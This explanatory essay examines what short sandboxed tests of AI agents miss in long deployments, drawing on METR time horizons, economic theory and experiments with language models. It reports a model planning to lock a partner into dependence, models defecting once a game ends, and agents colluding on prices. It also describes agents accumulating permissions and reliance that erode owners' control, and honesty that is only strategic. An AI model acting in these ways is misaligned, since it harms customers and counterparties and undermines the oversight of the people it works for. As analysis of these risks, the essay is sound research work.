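# Adaptive counterparties, reputation and accumulated influence: what short tests of AI agents leave out

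## What do short agentic tasks leave out?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions as well as answer questions. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it an instruction and tools such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a way to send money. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next request. Each pass through this loop is called a turn. The agent continues until it reports that the work is done or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process.

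Researchers mostly test agents on short agentic tasks, which are bounded jobs of minutes to hours, such as repairing a program or finding a fact on the web. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed test environment whose events have no effect outside it, so a deleted file or a mistaken payment harms nobody. When the agent stops, a program or a human judge scores the result. The evaluator then resets the sandbox to its starting state, so the next run begins with the same files and accounts and an agent that has no record of the last attempt.

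METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, works this way. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then launch six independent runs of every task in a larger set, roughly 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they look for reward hacks, runs that earned the score by a trick instead of doing the work. Resetting makes the six runs comparable, since otherwise the second would start with whatever the first had broken.

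In a long-running deployment, an agent works for days to months in an environment that keeps its state. Suppose an agent runs a small shop for 90 days. It orders stock by email, sets prices, answers complaints, pays the bills and leaves instructions for a part-time assistant who fills the shelves. Each morning the shop is as it was at the end of the previous day, including any debts and annoyed customers. The agent's counterparties are the people, firms and other agents that deal with it, which here include the suppliers, the customers, the assistant and the landlord.

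Suppose an evaluator gives the same agent a one-hour test, with the model, scaffold and tools unchanged. The agent gets an inbox with a dozen messages, a stock list and $5,000 in pretend money, and is told to restock a shop for the coming week as cheaply as it can. Language models play the suppliers. After an hour, a script checks the shelves, adds up the bill and produces a score, and the evaluator wipes everything. The shop is hypothetical, but Petersson (2026), in the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, describes how his company, Andon Labs, put agents in charge of a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm.

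### Turns, working hours and calendar days

A "long" task may be one that takes many turns, one that would take a skilled person many hours, or one that lasts many days while other people react to what the agent does. The best-known figures on AI progress, from METR's time horizon, measure task length in hours of skilled human work. METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

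To compute it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. In simplified form:

p(d) = 1 / (1 + (d/H)^β)

Here d is the time the task takes a person, p(d) is the chance that the agent succeeds, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent's chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people. METR says explicitly that it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count a series of easy tasks as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour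 task done a thousand times.

The original paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By March 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking that number literally. The models had nearly exhausted the task suite, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. This is because only 31 of the current suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

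Several re-analyses suggest that the trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times might cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

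METR has since extended the measurement in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are harder to measure. A news summary, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that progress stayed exponential on work a computer can check but lagged on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, though newer models came closer than those of a year before.

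OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of real internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had at least doubled since March. They are still well below what a 12-hour horizon would suggest, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI's tasks and scoring differ from METR's.

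None of these figures measures how well an agent would run a shop. Horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. A January 2026 note by METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on reading the screen than for software tasks. A more important limit is that METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, while most jobs, as it notes, involve dealing with other people. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. This work takes many turns, would take a person hours, and requires the agent to remember what it has done. But even if the work lasted a month, the agent would not deal with anyone who might charge it more next week because of how it treated them this week.

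Most tests are short even by the simplest measure, the number of turns. Petersson showed a chart of approximate turns per task on well-known benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models.

| Approximate turns | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 10 | MCP Atlas, τ-bench, OfficeQA |
| 30 | OSWorld, Toolathlon, BrowseComp, FinanceAgent |
| 75 | SWE-Bench Pro, typical tasks in Terminal-Bench |
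| 175 | APEX-Agents, hard tasks in Terminal-Bench, cybersecurity and science tasks |
| 2,000 | Vending-Bench 2, Vending-Bench Arena |

He acknowledged that Claude had generated the chart and that he had not looked at every benchmark. He also has a stake in the comparison because his company built the two entries at the bottom. Still, the gap is wide enough that it would remain even if the chart had a good deal of error. Two thousand turns is more than eleven times the number in the next row and 200 times the number in the top row. But that is still few turns for running a business. Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, spreads them over 365 simulated days, which leaves five or six a day.

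### The contrast in notation

Write sₜ for the state of the environment at turn t (the files, the stock, the bank balance) and aₜ for what the agent does at that turn. In a short task with nobody else in it, the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

The rule f may be partly random. At the end of each run, the evaluator scores the final state or the record of the whole run, then resets the environment to s₀. Because every run starts from s₀, the runs are independent, and an average over them estimates how often the agent succeeds.

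In a deployment other people act too. Write bₜ for everything the counterparties do at turn t, and hₜ for the history, the full list of what the agent and the counterparties have done up to then:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ), where bₜ = g(hₜ)

The function g represents how counterparties respond to the past. Each counterparty knows only part of the history hₜ, and some of that secondhand. No evaluator restores the initial state s₀ at the end of the week, so there is only one history, and each day starts where the previous one ended.

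The shop shows how the extra term can change the result. Suppose that on day 3 the agent falsely tells its main supplier that a rival has quoted 10% less. The supplier matches the price, and the agent saves $80 on an $800 order. The one-hour test ends there, with a better score. In the shop, the agent places 13 weekly orders over the 90 days. If the supplier never finds out, the lie saves the agent $1,040. If the supplier talks to the rival on day 20, the agent has saved $240 on three orders. If the supplier then charges 5% above the normal price for the remaining ten, the agent loses $400 and ends up $160 worse off than if it had told the truth. The figures are arbitrary, but the one-hour test gives the same $80 in both cases, however many times the evaluator repeats it.

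The second formula reduces to the first if the state sₜ includes the supplier's memory of the lie and everything else that anyone remembers, because the next state then depends only on the current state and what happens now. The difference is therefore in what the state contains. The state of a deployment includes what people remember and believe about the agent and what they have come to rely on it for, while the state of a short task includes these things only if a designer has written them in. A short task may contain a simulated counterparty, a program (usually a language model) that plays a customer or supplier and may react to what the agent said ten minutes earlier. But its memory of the agent is at most an hour old, unless someone has invented an older one for it, and the reset erases it.

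### Four missing dynamics

Much of what the term hₜ adds falls under four headings. Adaptation happens when counterparties change their behaviour in response to what the agent has done. For example, customers who learn that it gives a discount to anyone who complains begin to complain more. An environment where this happens is called a reactive environment. Reputation is what counterparties believe about the agent from its past conduct, and act on. A new supplier may refuse credit because of a story heard from an old one. Accumulation is the build-up over time of money, permissions, trust and other people's dependence on the agent. By day 60, the shop's agent may hold the bank login and the only complete record of who owes what. Feedback occurs when the agent's outputs alter the inputs to its later decisions. For example, it orders less tea, sells less because the shelf is often empty, and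 takes the low sales as a sign that nobody wants tea.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *Emergence World*, a paper on simulated societies. They write that most evaluations of agents "look like exams" and last minutes or hours, whereas deployments run for weeks to months. They say short benchmarks are not designed to reveal things such as drift in behaviour, coalitions among agents and the spread of conduct from one agent to another. Their paper presents a platform for studying these effects, so they have an interest in the gap being large, but they describe short benchmarks as complementary to their own work.

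### Why the gap matters for judging alignment

Alignment concerns whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. If most evaluations last minutes or hours, most of the evidence on agents' conduct comes from short tests, but some of the conduct that worries safety researchers takes longer to develop. An agent would need many days of ordinary operation to gather so much money and so many permissions that its owners could not easily overrule it, and a one-hour test includes nobody who could come to depend on it. The beginnings of such conduct have appeared in a longer simulation. Petersson quotes the reasoning of Claude Fable 5, which was running a simulated business and saw a chance to profit by "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Petersson was unsure whether the plan would even be illegal. The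 benchmark scores the money balance after a year, so if it worked, a plan of this kind could only have raised the score.

A short test can, in principle, reproduce a moment from late in a long deployment. If the operator leaves the model alone, its parameters are the same on day 60 as in the first hour, and every action is a response to the text in front of it. An evaluator could therefore copy that text into a sandbox and see what the agent does within minutes. Operators do sometimes change the model, though. Andon Labs' San Francisco store ran on three successive Claude models between March and June 2026. Even when the model stays the same, an evaluator would have difficulty knowing the text in advance, because by day 60 it includes the agent's own notes and replies from people it has pleased or cheated, all shaped partly by its earlier actions. Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety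 analysis for long-running agents should examine the whole deployed system (the agents, their environment and the feedback between them) instead of the model alone. Whether that follows depends on how much counterparties and their memories change what the agent does, and not only the consequences of its actions.

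## How do counterparties who adapt and remember change what an agent does?

An agent that behaves exactly as it did in testing can still get very different results when counterparties adapt. If they also remember, an agent that looks ahead has a reason to behave differently. Economists have studied both effects for decades in governments and firms.

### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s economists had statistical models of whole economies that forecast the next few quarters well. Government advisers also used these models to compare policies: they changed the policy in a simulation and watched what happened to output and jobs. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that the success of the forecasts gave no reason to trust the comparisons. He wrote the models in this form:

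yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here y is the state of the economy, x covers policy and other outside influences, and ε represents random shocks. θ is a list of numbers economists estimate from past data, such as the share of extra income that households spend. To compare policies, the advisers changed x and held θ fixed. But θ describes decisions people made while they expected the old policy to continue. If the policy changes, people expect something different and decide differently, so θ changes too. Lucas proposed writing it as θ(λ), where λ is the rule the government follows.

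One of Lucas's examples was the Phillips curve, the statistical tendency for high inflation and low unemployment to occur together. In his version, each seller sees the price of its own goods but cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects demand for them or general inflation, so an unexpected burst of inflation leads sellers to produce more. While average inflation stays the same, the data show a steady trade-off in which more inflation brings more output. If a government relies on that trade-off and raises inflation permanently, sellers come to expect the higher rate and the extra output does not last.

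A fixed test of an AI agent relies on the same assumption. Suppose an evaluator builds a test from last month's emails to the shop. The customers who wrote them were responding to whoever ran the shop then, so the test measures the agent against their past behaviour. In the earlier notation, the evaluator replays a recorded bₜ and leaves out the function g that would produce a new one.

The size of the error depends on how fast counterparties learn. Suppose a shop has 100 customers a day, and its agent grants half of all undeserved discount requests, losing $5 on each one it grants. At first 2% of customers ask, so the shop loses $5 a day. As customers hear that the requests often succeed, the share who ask grows by 20% a day. After 18 days about 53 customers ask and the daily loss is about $133, even though the agent still grants half of the requests. A forecast based on the first day would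 put the total loss by then at $95, but the shop has lost about $774. This growth has to stop by day 22, when it would need more customers than the shop has.

An evaluator who uses the fixed test to choose between agents may also pick the wrong one. Suppose a second agent refuses every undeserved request, but its strictness drives away honest customers worth $10 a day. The generous agent does better on the fixed test, where it loses only $5. After four days, though, it loses more per day than the strict agent, and the gap keeps growing. The strict agent's customers learn that asking is pointless. The growth rate therefore depends on the agent's policy, just as θ depends on λ, so the evaluator can't measure it once and reuse it for every agent.

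Lucas thought people sometimes adapt quickly, arguing that an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge would change households' spending habits immediately. Similarly, a customer who posts the discount trick online could change the behavior of the shop's other customers overnight. Lucas also thought that outsiders can predict people's responses only when those people understand the rule they face. An agent that judges each request afresh, partly by its wording, follows no rule that anyone could announce, so its customers' responses are harder to forecast.

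Lucas accepted that his argument matters only occasionally for short-term forecasts. A one-hour test can be good evidence about the agent's next hour. It is much weaker evidence about the third week, as Anthropic found when customers of Project Vend, a shop run by its model Claude, learned to talk the agent into discounts.

### When honesty pays

An agent that expects counterparties to remember may act differently from the start. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players meet repeatedly and can base each move on what has happened so far.

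Suppose the shop's agent could cheat a supplier, for example by denying that a delivery arrived, and gain $200 once. The supplier would then stop dealing with it, and the shop would lose trade worth $30 a week. Let d be the probability, each week, that the relationship would otherwise continue for another week. (The shop might close, or the supplier might retire.) The expected value of the future trade is

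30d + 30d² + 30d³ + … = 30d/(1 − d)

Honesty pays if this is at least $200, so d must be at least 200/230, or about 0.87. A relationship with that chance of continuing lasts an average of 1/(1 − d) weeks, or nearly eight, counting the current one.

The threshold depends on whether the supplier finds out about the trick and whether it tells others. If the supplier has only an even chance of finding out, the expected loss halves, and honesty pays only if d is at least 0.93, which means an expected relationship of just over 14 weeks. If the supplier is certain to find out and warns two others who each bring the shop $30 a week, the agent loses $90 a week. Honesty then pays if d is at least 0.69, or a little over three weeks. A reputation that spreads can therefore keep an agent honest even when the relationship alone is too short to do so.

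In a one-hour test that ends with a reset, d is in fact zero. An agent that takes the $200 there might leave it alone in a shop that will stay open for another year, so a one-off task can overstate misconduct that reputation would deter in deployment. But if the instructions describe a shop with a long future and the agent believes them, it may behave as though d were high, and the test would be closer to the real case than its length suggests.

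Most experiments use the prisoner's dilemma instead of a supplier. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In a common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. In a repeated game against a partner who never forgives, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d), while defecting from the start is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is therefore at least as good if d is at least one half. Even then it isn't guaranteed, because two players who each expect the other to defect have no reason to cooperate.

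### Known endings and names worth spending

These calculations assume that nobody knows which week will be the last. Suppose the shop's lease ends after week 13 and both sides know it. In week 13 the agent has no future trade to lose, so it cheats if it cares only about profit. The supplier foresees this and refuses to deal that week. But then the agent has nothing to protect in week 12 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction and the resulting collapse of cooperation unravelling.

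The economist Reinhard Selten described a case where backward induction seems plainly wrong, which he called the chain-store paradox. A company has a shop in each of many towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open. By backward induction, the company never fights a rival. Fighting in the last town would frighten nobody, so the company gives way there. It therefore gains nothing by fighting in the town before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Yet common sense suggests that the company should fight the early rivals with ruinous price cuts to frighten off the later ones.

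Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt about the company's motives restores the common-sense result. In their model, a rival who enters gains b if the company gives way and loses 1 − b if it fights, with b between 0 and 1. A weak company loses 1 by fighting and nothing by giving way. A strong company does better by fighting than by giving way, perhaps because it enjoys being tough. Either kind earns more than 1 when the rival stays out. Rivals can't see which kind they face, so they start with a probability p that the company is strong and revise it as they see what happens in earlier towns.

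In their worked case p starts at 1/10 and b is 1/2. Suppose there are 100 rivals. While many towns remain, even a weak company would fight, since one fight costs it 1 and giving way would show every later rival that it is weak. The rivals can work this out, so the first 96 stay out. A weak company might give way to rival 97, but the chance of a fight is still 80%, so that rival stays out too. Rival 98 enters. A weak company now fights with probability one third, and if it fights, the later rivals raise p to 1/4. In the last town a weak company always gives way. The number of exposed towns depends on p and b, not on the total number of rivals, so with 1,000 rivals the first 997 would stay out. A companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), reached a similar conclusion, that a fight that makes no sense on its own can be worthwhile because it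 deters others.

The same reasoning applies to reputation. Suppose suppliers think there is a small chance that the shop's agent pays its bills even when it could get away with not paying. An agent that cares only about money then has a reason to pay every bill for months, because each payment lets suppliers keep believing it may be honest. Near the end, when too little time remains for its reputation to earn anything more, it can run up a large debt and keep the money.

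The model also shows why a long clean record can be weak evidence. In the worked case, p stays at exactly 1/10 while the first 97 rivals watch. Even if one of the first 96 had entered and met a fight, p would not have moved, because both kinds of company would have fought. An observation helps distinguish two hypotheses only if they predict different things. Sixty days of paid bills are good evidence about whether an agent is competent to pay bills, but weak evidence about whether it would pay when nobody could punish it, if a purely selfish agent would have paid for the same 60 days.

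Whether this worry applies to language models depends on whether they plan like the weak company in Kreps and Wilson's model, which reasons perfectly about a distant ending. The model also assumes that rivals observe every earlier move. In some versions of it, small errors in what the rivals observe make the reputation effect disappear.

### Taking away the reward for a good name

An evaluator can test whether an agent's good conduct is strategic by giving the agent the same choice twice, once with its reputation at stake and once without. To remove the stake, the evaluator can announce a last round, hide the agent's identity from its partners, or promise to wipe the partners' records after the agent has acted. If the agent behaves worse when its reputation no longer matters, some of its good conduct was probably strategic.

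If an agent's conduct does not change in an anonymous last round, there are at least three possible explanations. The agent may value honesty for its own sake, it may not have noticed or understood that nothing was at stake, or it may have suspected a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Even an anonymous last round in a sandbox has one observer, the evaluator, so a model that cares about its standing with its developer would still have a reputation to protect.

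How to interpret cooperation also depends on whether players know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its earlier version on this point. The players cooperated in 89% to 95% of choices through round 15, which would have contradicted backward induction if they had known that round 15 was the last. Nobody had told them, and cooperation can be rational in a game with an unknown ending. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing sessions with a stated chance of another round against sessions with a known final round, for both humans and models.

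An agent whose partners have forgotten its past still has a reason to behave well, because it can build a new reputation with them. Wiping its record removes that reason only if the agent knows about the wipe before it acts. For instance, an operator might tell the agent on Friday that the shop will reopen on Monday under a new name and with new suppliers.

### What language models do when the game ends

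Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 standard games. For the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso told the models the payoffs described above and that there would be ten rounds, and labelled the choices with neutral letters. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% of choices for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People who play a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

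Models that had behaved somewhat alike diverged in the last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round 1 and more than half the time through round 9, but never in round 10, the last. The words "trust" and "reputation" were frequent in its written reasoning until round 9, then gave way to "strategic" and "defect". Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 99% or 100% of the time at the start and still cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds. In earlier experiments, people typically cooperated in 10% to 20% of final rounds. Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation-building equilibrium in work by Kreps and colleagues. He suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, or may not be inclined to apply backward induction.

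Much of Claude Opus 4.6's fall in cooperation from round 1 could be ordinary retaliation, since some of its opponents were simple programs that always defect or choose at random. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. A player with those habits would cooperate 57% of the time in any round if about 60% of its opponents had cooperated the round before, even if it didn't treat the ending differently. Retaliation of this kind couldn't produce a sudden drop to zero, so there would still be a real difference from Gemini 3 Pro. But each frontier model played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

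Other work finds the same endgame behaviour in some models. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), Mistral's Mixtral model defected in the last round of a three-round game against a partner that had cooperated twice. It gave the reason that "there are no future rounds to consider for reciprocity". *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) uses a game in which two agents choose quantities, and the payoffs imply that they do best jointly when each chooses 3.75. When the experimenters made the opponent jump to 5.625, the agent retaliated with 5. It returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut its quantity sharply, which the researchers treated as an apology. The agent then raised its quantity to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the last round, which was its most profitable selfish reply.

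Smaller models may not change their behaviour when a game is about to end. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the rules described an open-ended game than a finite one, by 1.8 to 3.3 of the game's tokens, yet it did not defect in the final round. The paper interprets this to mean that the model associates the type of game with a level of cooperation and does not reason back from the end. An evaluator who saw such a model behave well in a last-round test would learn almost nothing about its values.

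Models also differ in how they respond when a game is likely to end sooner. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. After its opponent exploited it, Gemini returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time in the 10% setting and 1.7% in the 25% setting. At 75% it always defected, which is rational with the usual payoffs because there is only a 25% chance of another round. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance of ending rose, and at 75% it always cooperated.

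### Anonymity and reputation systems

People cooperate much less with strangers they will not meet again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners between rounds. Most of the language models cooperated about as often with strangers as with a fixed partner, or more often. Alibaba's Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. The cooperation rate of Google's Gemma fell the most, from 93% to 88%, while that of Microsoft's Phi rose from 28% to 50%.

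The rise in cooperation from 28% to 50% when partners become strangers is hard to explain by the models' values or by strategy. Some of these models were probably not tracking whom they were dealing with. The result is also a reason to doubt language models as stand-ins for customers and suppliers in simulations, since real people would have become far less cooperative. *SODE* (2026) uses a stricter design. Five agents play repeated matches and see only anonymous totals of past cooperation and defection, so none can build a reputation across matches. The paper then tracks whether the first defection comes earlier from one match to the next, as it does when people learn that the end is coming.

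Agents use records of each other's behavior when they have them. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) (MASs are multi-agent systems) tests RepuNet, a system in which agents rate and gossip about each other. Cooperation held up with RepuNet but eventually collapsed without it. Unlike people, the agents passed on mostly positive gossip, so a cheat in a market of such agents might keep a good reputation for longer than among human traders.

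*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. In other respects, they responded to reputation in ways that theory does not predict. Giving agents more detail on the circumstances of a partner's past conduct slightly reduced cooperation. Under the reputation system, models cooperated more when future rounds were less likely, although this should have weakened their incentive to cooperate. In the first round of two of the games, before anyone had a record, most models other than Gemini took advantage of the others 50% to 100% of the time, whereas a forward-looking agent would have used that round to start building a good reputation.

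The experiments suggest that current models react strongly to what a partner has just done. Some frontier models also plan for the end of the game. There is less evidence that they decide how much to invest in a reputation based on how long they expect to benefit from it, as Kreps and Wilson's weak company does. But these games are short, with only a few points at stake, and a model could give the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma without applying it when dealing with a supplier.

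Operators replace the models behind deployed agents, which creates a problem that no single game can show. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. Suppliers trust the shop and may not know which model runs it, so a model installed on day 40 inherits the good reputation that its predecessor earned.

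### Prices that rise without an agreement

The closest studies of how agents shape each other's conduct involve repeated pricing. The concern is tacit collusion, where rival sellers keep prices high without an agreement because each expects the other to answer a price cut with a price war. Before language models, researchers had shown that simple learning programs could reach such prices, but only after long and costly training.

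Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, removed that obstacle. They put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms for 300 periods and told each agent to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw both firms' prices, and its own sales and profit, for the last 100 periods, and could leave itself plans and insights in two separate files. The agents could communicate only through prices, and the instructions did not mention collusion or that the rival was a computer.

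The researchers ran this 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version only repeated that the agent should protect its profits, while the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, meaning the prices at which neither firm could gain in a single period by changing its price alone. The version about protecting profits led to substantially higher prices than the other, and to total profits near those of a monopolist that owned both firms, though a shop owner would have had little reason to expect such a small difference in wording to matter.

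To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset runs to a point early in the game, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and compared the next price with the original one. Across 3,024 trials, this raised prices by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by about the same amount. The agents also punished price cuts. In runs with the wording that led to higher prices, a $1 drop in the rival's price was associated with a drop of about 10 cents in the agent's own price one period later, compared with about 2 cents with the other wording.

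In the 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Average profit in the last 50 periods was 27.19, between the competitive level of 22.29 and the monopoly level of 33.75, so the problem persisted with a newer and more capable model. The pattern also appeared in auctions. GPT-4 bidders told that lower bids bring higher profits kept 11.5% of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6% for bidders told that higher bids win more often.

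Asking the model directly would not have revealed this. In October 2024 the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it said it would not. The answer may have been sincere, in that the model's reasoning contained no plan for a cartel. The high prices arose over many periods because the two agents were each cautious about provoking the other.

The agents also needed their own memory to price well. When the researchers erased both memory files between periods in a version with a single firm, only 6 of 12 runs found the most profitable price, against 12 of 12 with the files intact. An evaluator who wants to test an agent without a reputation should therefore erase what its partners know but keep the agent's own notes. Otherwise, a loss of competence caused by the missing notes could be mistaken for a change in character. Memory also helps agents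 avoid competing. *Institutional AI* (2026) tries to replicate a 2024 finding by Lin and colleagues that agents with persistent memory, selling several goods, divided the market between them without exchanging messages. In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents can email each other, they have explicitly agreed on prices.

These laboratory markets are simple, with known costs and mostly two sellers, and both theory and experiments with people suggest that collusion becomes harder with more firms. But there is some evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations in places with two competing firms. Margins rose after both firms had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Testing either firm's software against a rival without it would not have revealed this effect.

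## What happens when resources, influence and side effects build up over weeks?

A 90-day deployment would differ from a one-hour test even if no customer or supplier changed their behaviour. The agent's money, its access to accounts, the habits of the people around it and its mistakes carry over from one day to the next.

### Compounding and early luck

Two agents run identical shops and reinvest all their profit in stock. One shop grows in value by 2.0% a day and the other by 1.5%. After one day the better agent is ahead by half a percent. After 90 days its shop is worth 1.02⁹⁰ = 5.94 times its starting value, against 1.015⁹⁰ = 3.82 times for the other, a lead of about 56%.

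A one-day test would struggle to identify the better agent. If the agents' average daily growth differs by half a percentage point, and chance moves a day's growth up or down by about five points, an evaluator who runs each agent ten times will pick the worse one about 41% of the time. Each agent needs some 800 runs before the gap is twice its standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance). With that many runs, though, short tests can measure a steady growth rate, and the evaluator can calculate how it compounds.

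The cost of a mistake is harder to work out on paper because it depends on when the agent makes it. Suppose the shop starts with $5,000, and on day 1 the agent pays $500 for stock that never arrives. If the balance grows 2% a day, the shop ends day 90 with $26,744 instead of $29,716, a loss of nearly $3,000. The same mistake on day 90 costs $500. A short test with a fake supplier would record a $500 loss in both cases. The early loss grows only because the agent reinvests. If the shop earned a flat $50 a day whatever its balance, the loss would still be $500 at the end.

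An average over short runs can even have the wrong sign. A riskier agent running a shop might gain 22% on good days and lose 20% on bad ones, with equal chances. Its average day is a gain of 1%, and enough one-day tests would confirm that. But a good day and a bad day together multiply the balance by 1.22 × 0.80 = 0.976, a loss of 2.4%. After 90 days the typical shop, with 45 days of each kind, has about a third of its money left, and about 70% of shops have lost money. The average over all shops is still more than double the starting sum because a few very lucky ones have grown enormously, but an owner with only one shop will probably lose money.

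Luck can also have lasting effects when nobody makes a mistake and nothing grows. In one example, an agent running a shop displays one packet each of two equally good teas. Each customer takes a packet at random, and the agent replaces it and adds one more of the same kind because that kind is selling. After 90 sales, every split from 90–0 to 0–90 is equally likely, and in about 42% of shops one tea has made at least 80% of the sales. If every customer had chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of a split that uneven would be less than one in ten million. The first customer's choice alone raises that tea's expected share of later sales from a half to two thirds. This is path dependence, in which small early differences lead to lasting ones. Averaged over many shops, each tea makes half the sales from the first sale to the 90th, so the average doesn't reveal the effect.

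Early leads do not always last. If neither shop can grow beyond five times its starting size, the shop growing at 2.0% a day reaches that limit on day 82 and the other on day 109, after which they are the same size. A lead lasts when something preserves it, such as a supplier who gives the lowest price to whichever shop orders most.

### What an agent gathers

Money is only part of what an agent gathers in three months, and it is among the easiest things to take back. An owner who still controls the shop's account can empty it at any time. It is harder to undo what the agent has bought, such as a two-year lease on a storeroom.

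Permissions tend to grow because approving things is tedious. In week 1 the shop owner checks every order the agent places. By week 4, after 30 sensible orders, she lets it spend up to $500 without asking. In week 6 she gives it the bank login because a supplier needs paying on a Sunday. She could withdraw any of these permissions in a minute, but nothing prompts her to while the shop runs well, and she may not remember them all.

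The agent also learns things from the shop's email, such as the lowest price each supplier will accept and which customers never check their receipts. The owner can delete the agent's notes, but not the copies it has sent to others. The suppliers don't know what the agent knows about them, so they can't ask it to forget.

Suppliers' trust in the agent builds up slowly, and one discovered lie can end it. But an owner who finds out something bad about the agent has no quick way to make thirty suppliers trust it less. Dependence grows when people stop doing things for themselves. The part-time assistant used to know which supplier delivers on Fridays, but she has forgotten after two months of following the agent's instructions. Undoing this means teaching her again while the shop stays open.

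When an evaluator resets a sandbox, everything the agent has accumulated disappears at once. The closest thing the operator of a live agent can do is wipe its memory, which deletes its information about other people but leaves the money, the permissions and the suppliers' trust in place. A wipe can even make the shop's dependence on the agent more dangerous, because the agent no longer has a record of who owes what.

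### When building reliance pays

An agent that plans ahead has a reason to invest only if enough time remains for the investment to pay off. A $600 fridge that brings in $20 a day pays for itself after 30 days, so an agent with a week left should not buy it. The same applies to making other people rely on the agent. Petersson quoted a plan from Claude Fable 5 to lock a business partner into dependence, which would have been pointless if the simulation had been about to end.

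Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, works out this payback time for an AI that can only give advice. The model tracks the user's reliance r, the share of the user's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes from round to round like this:

rₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)rₜ + η(1 − rₜ)

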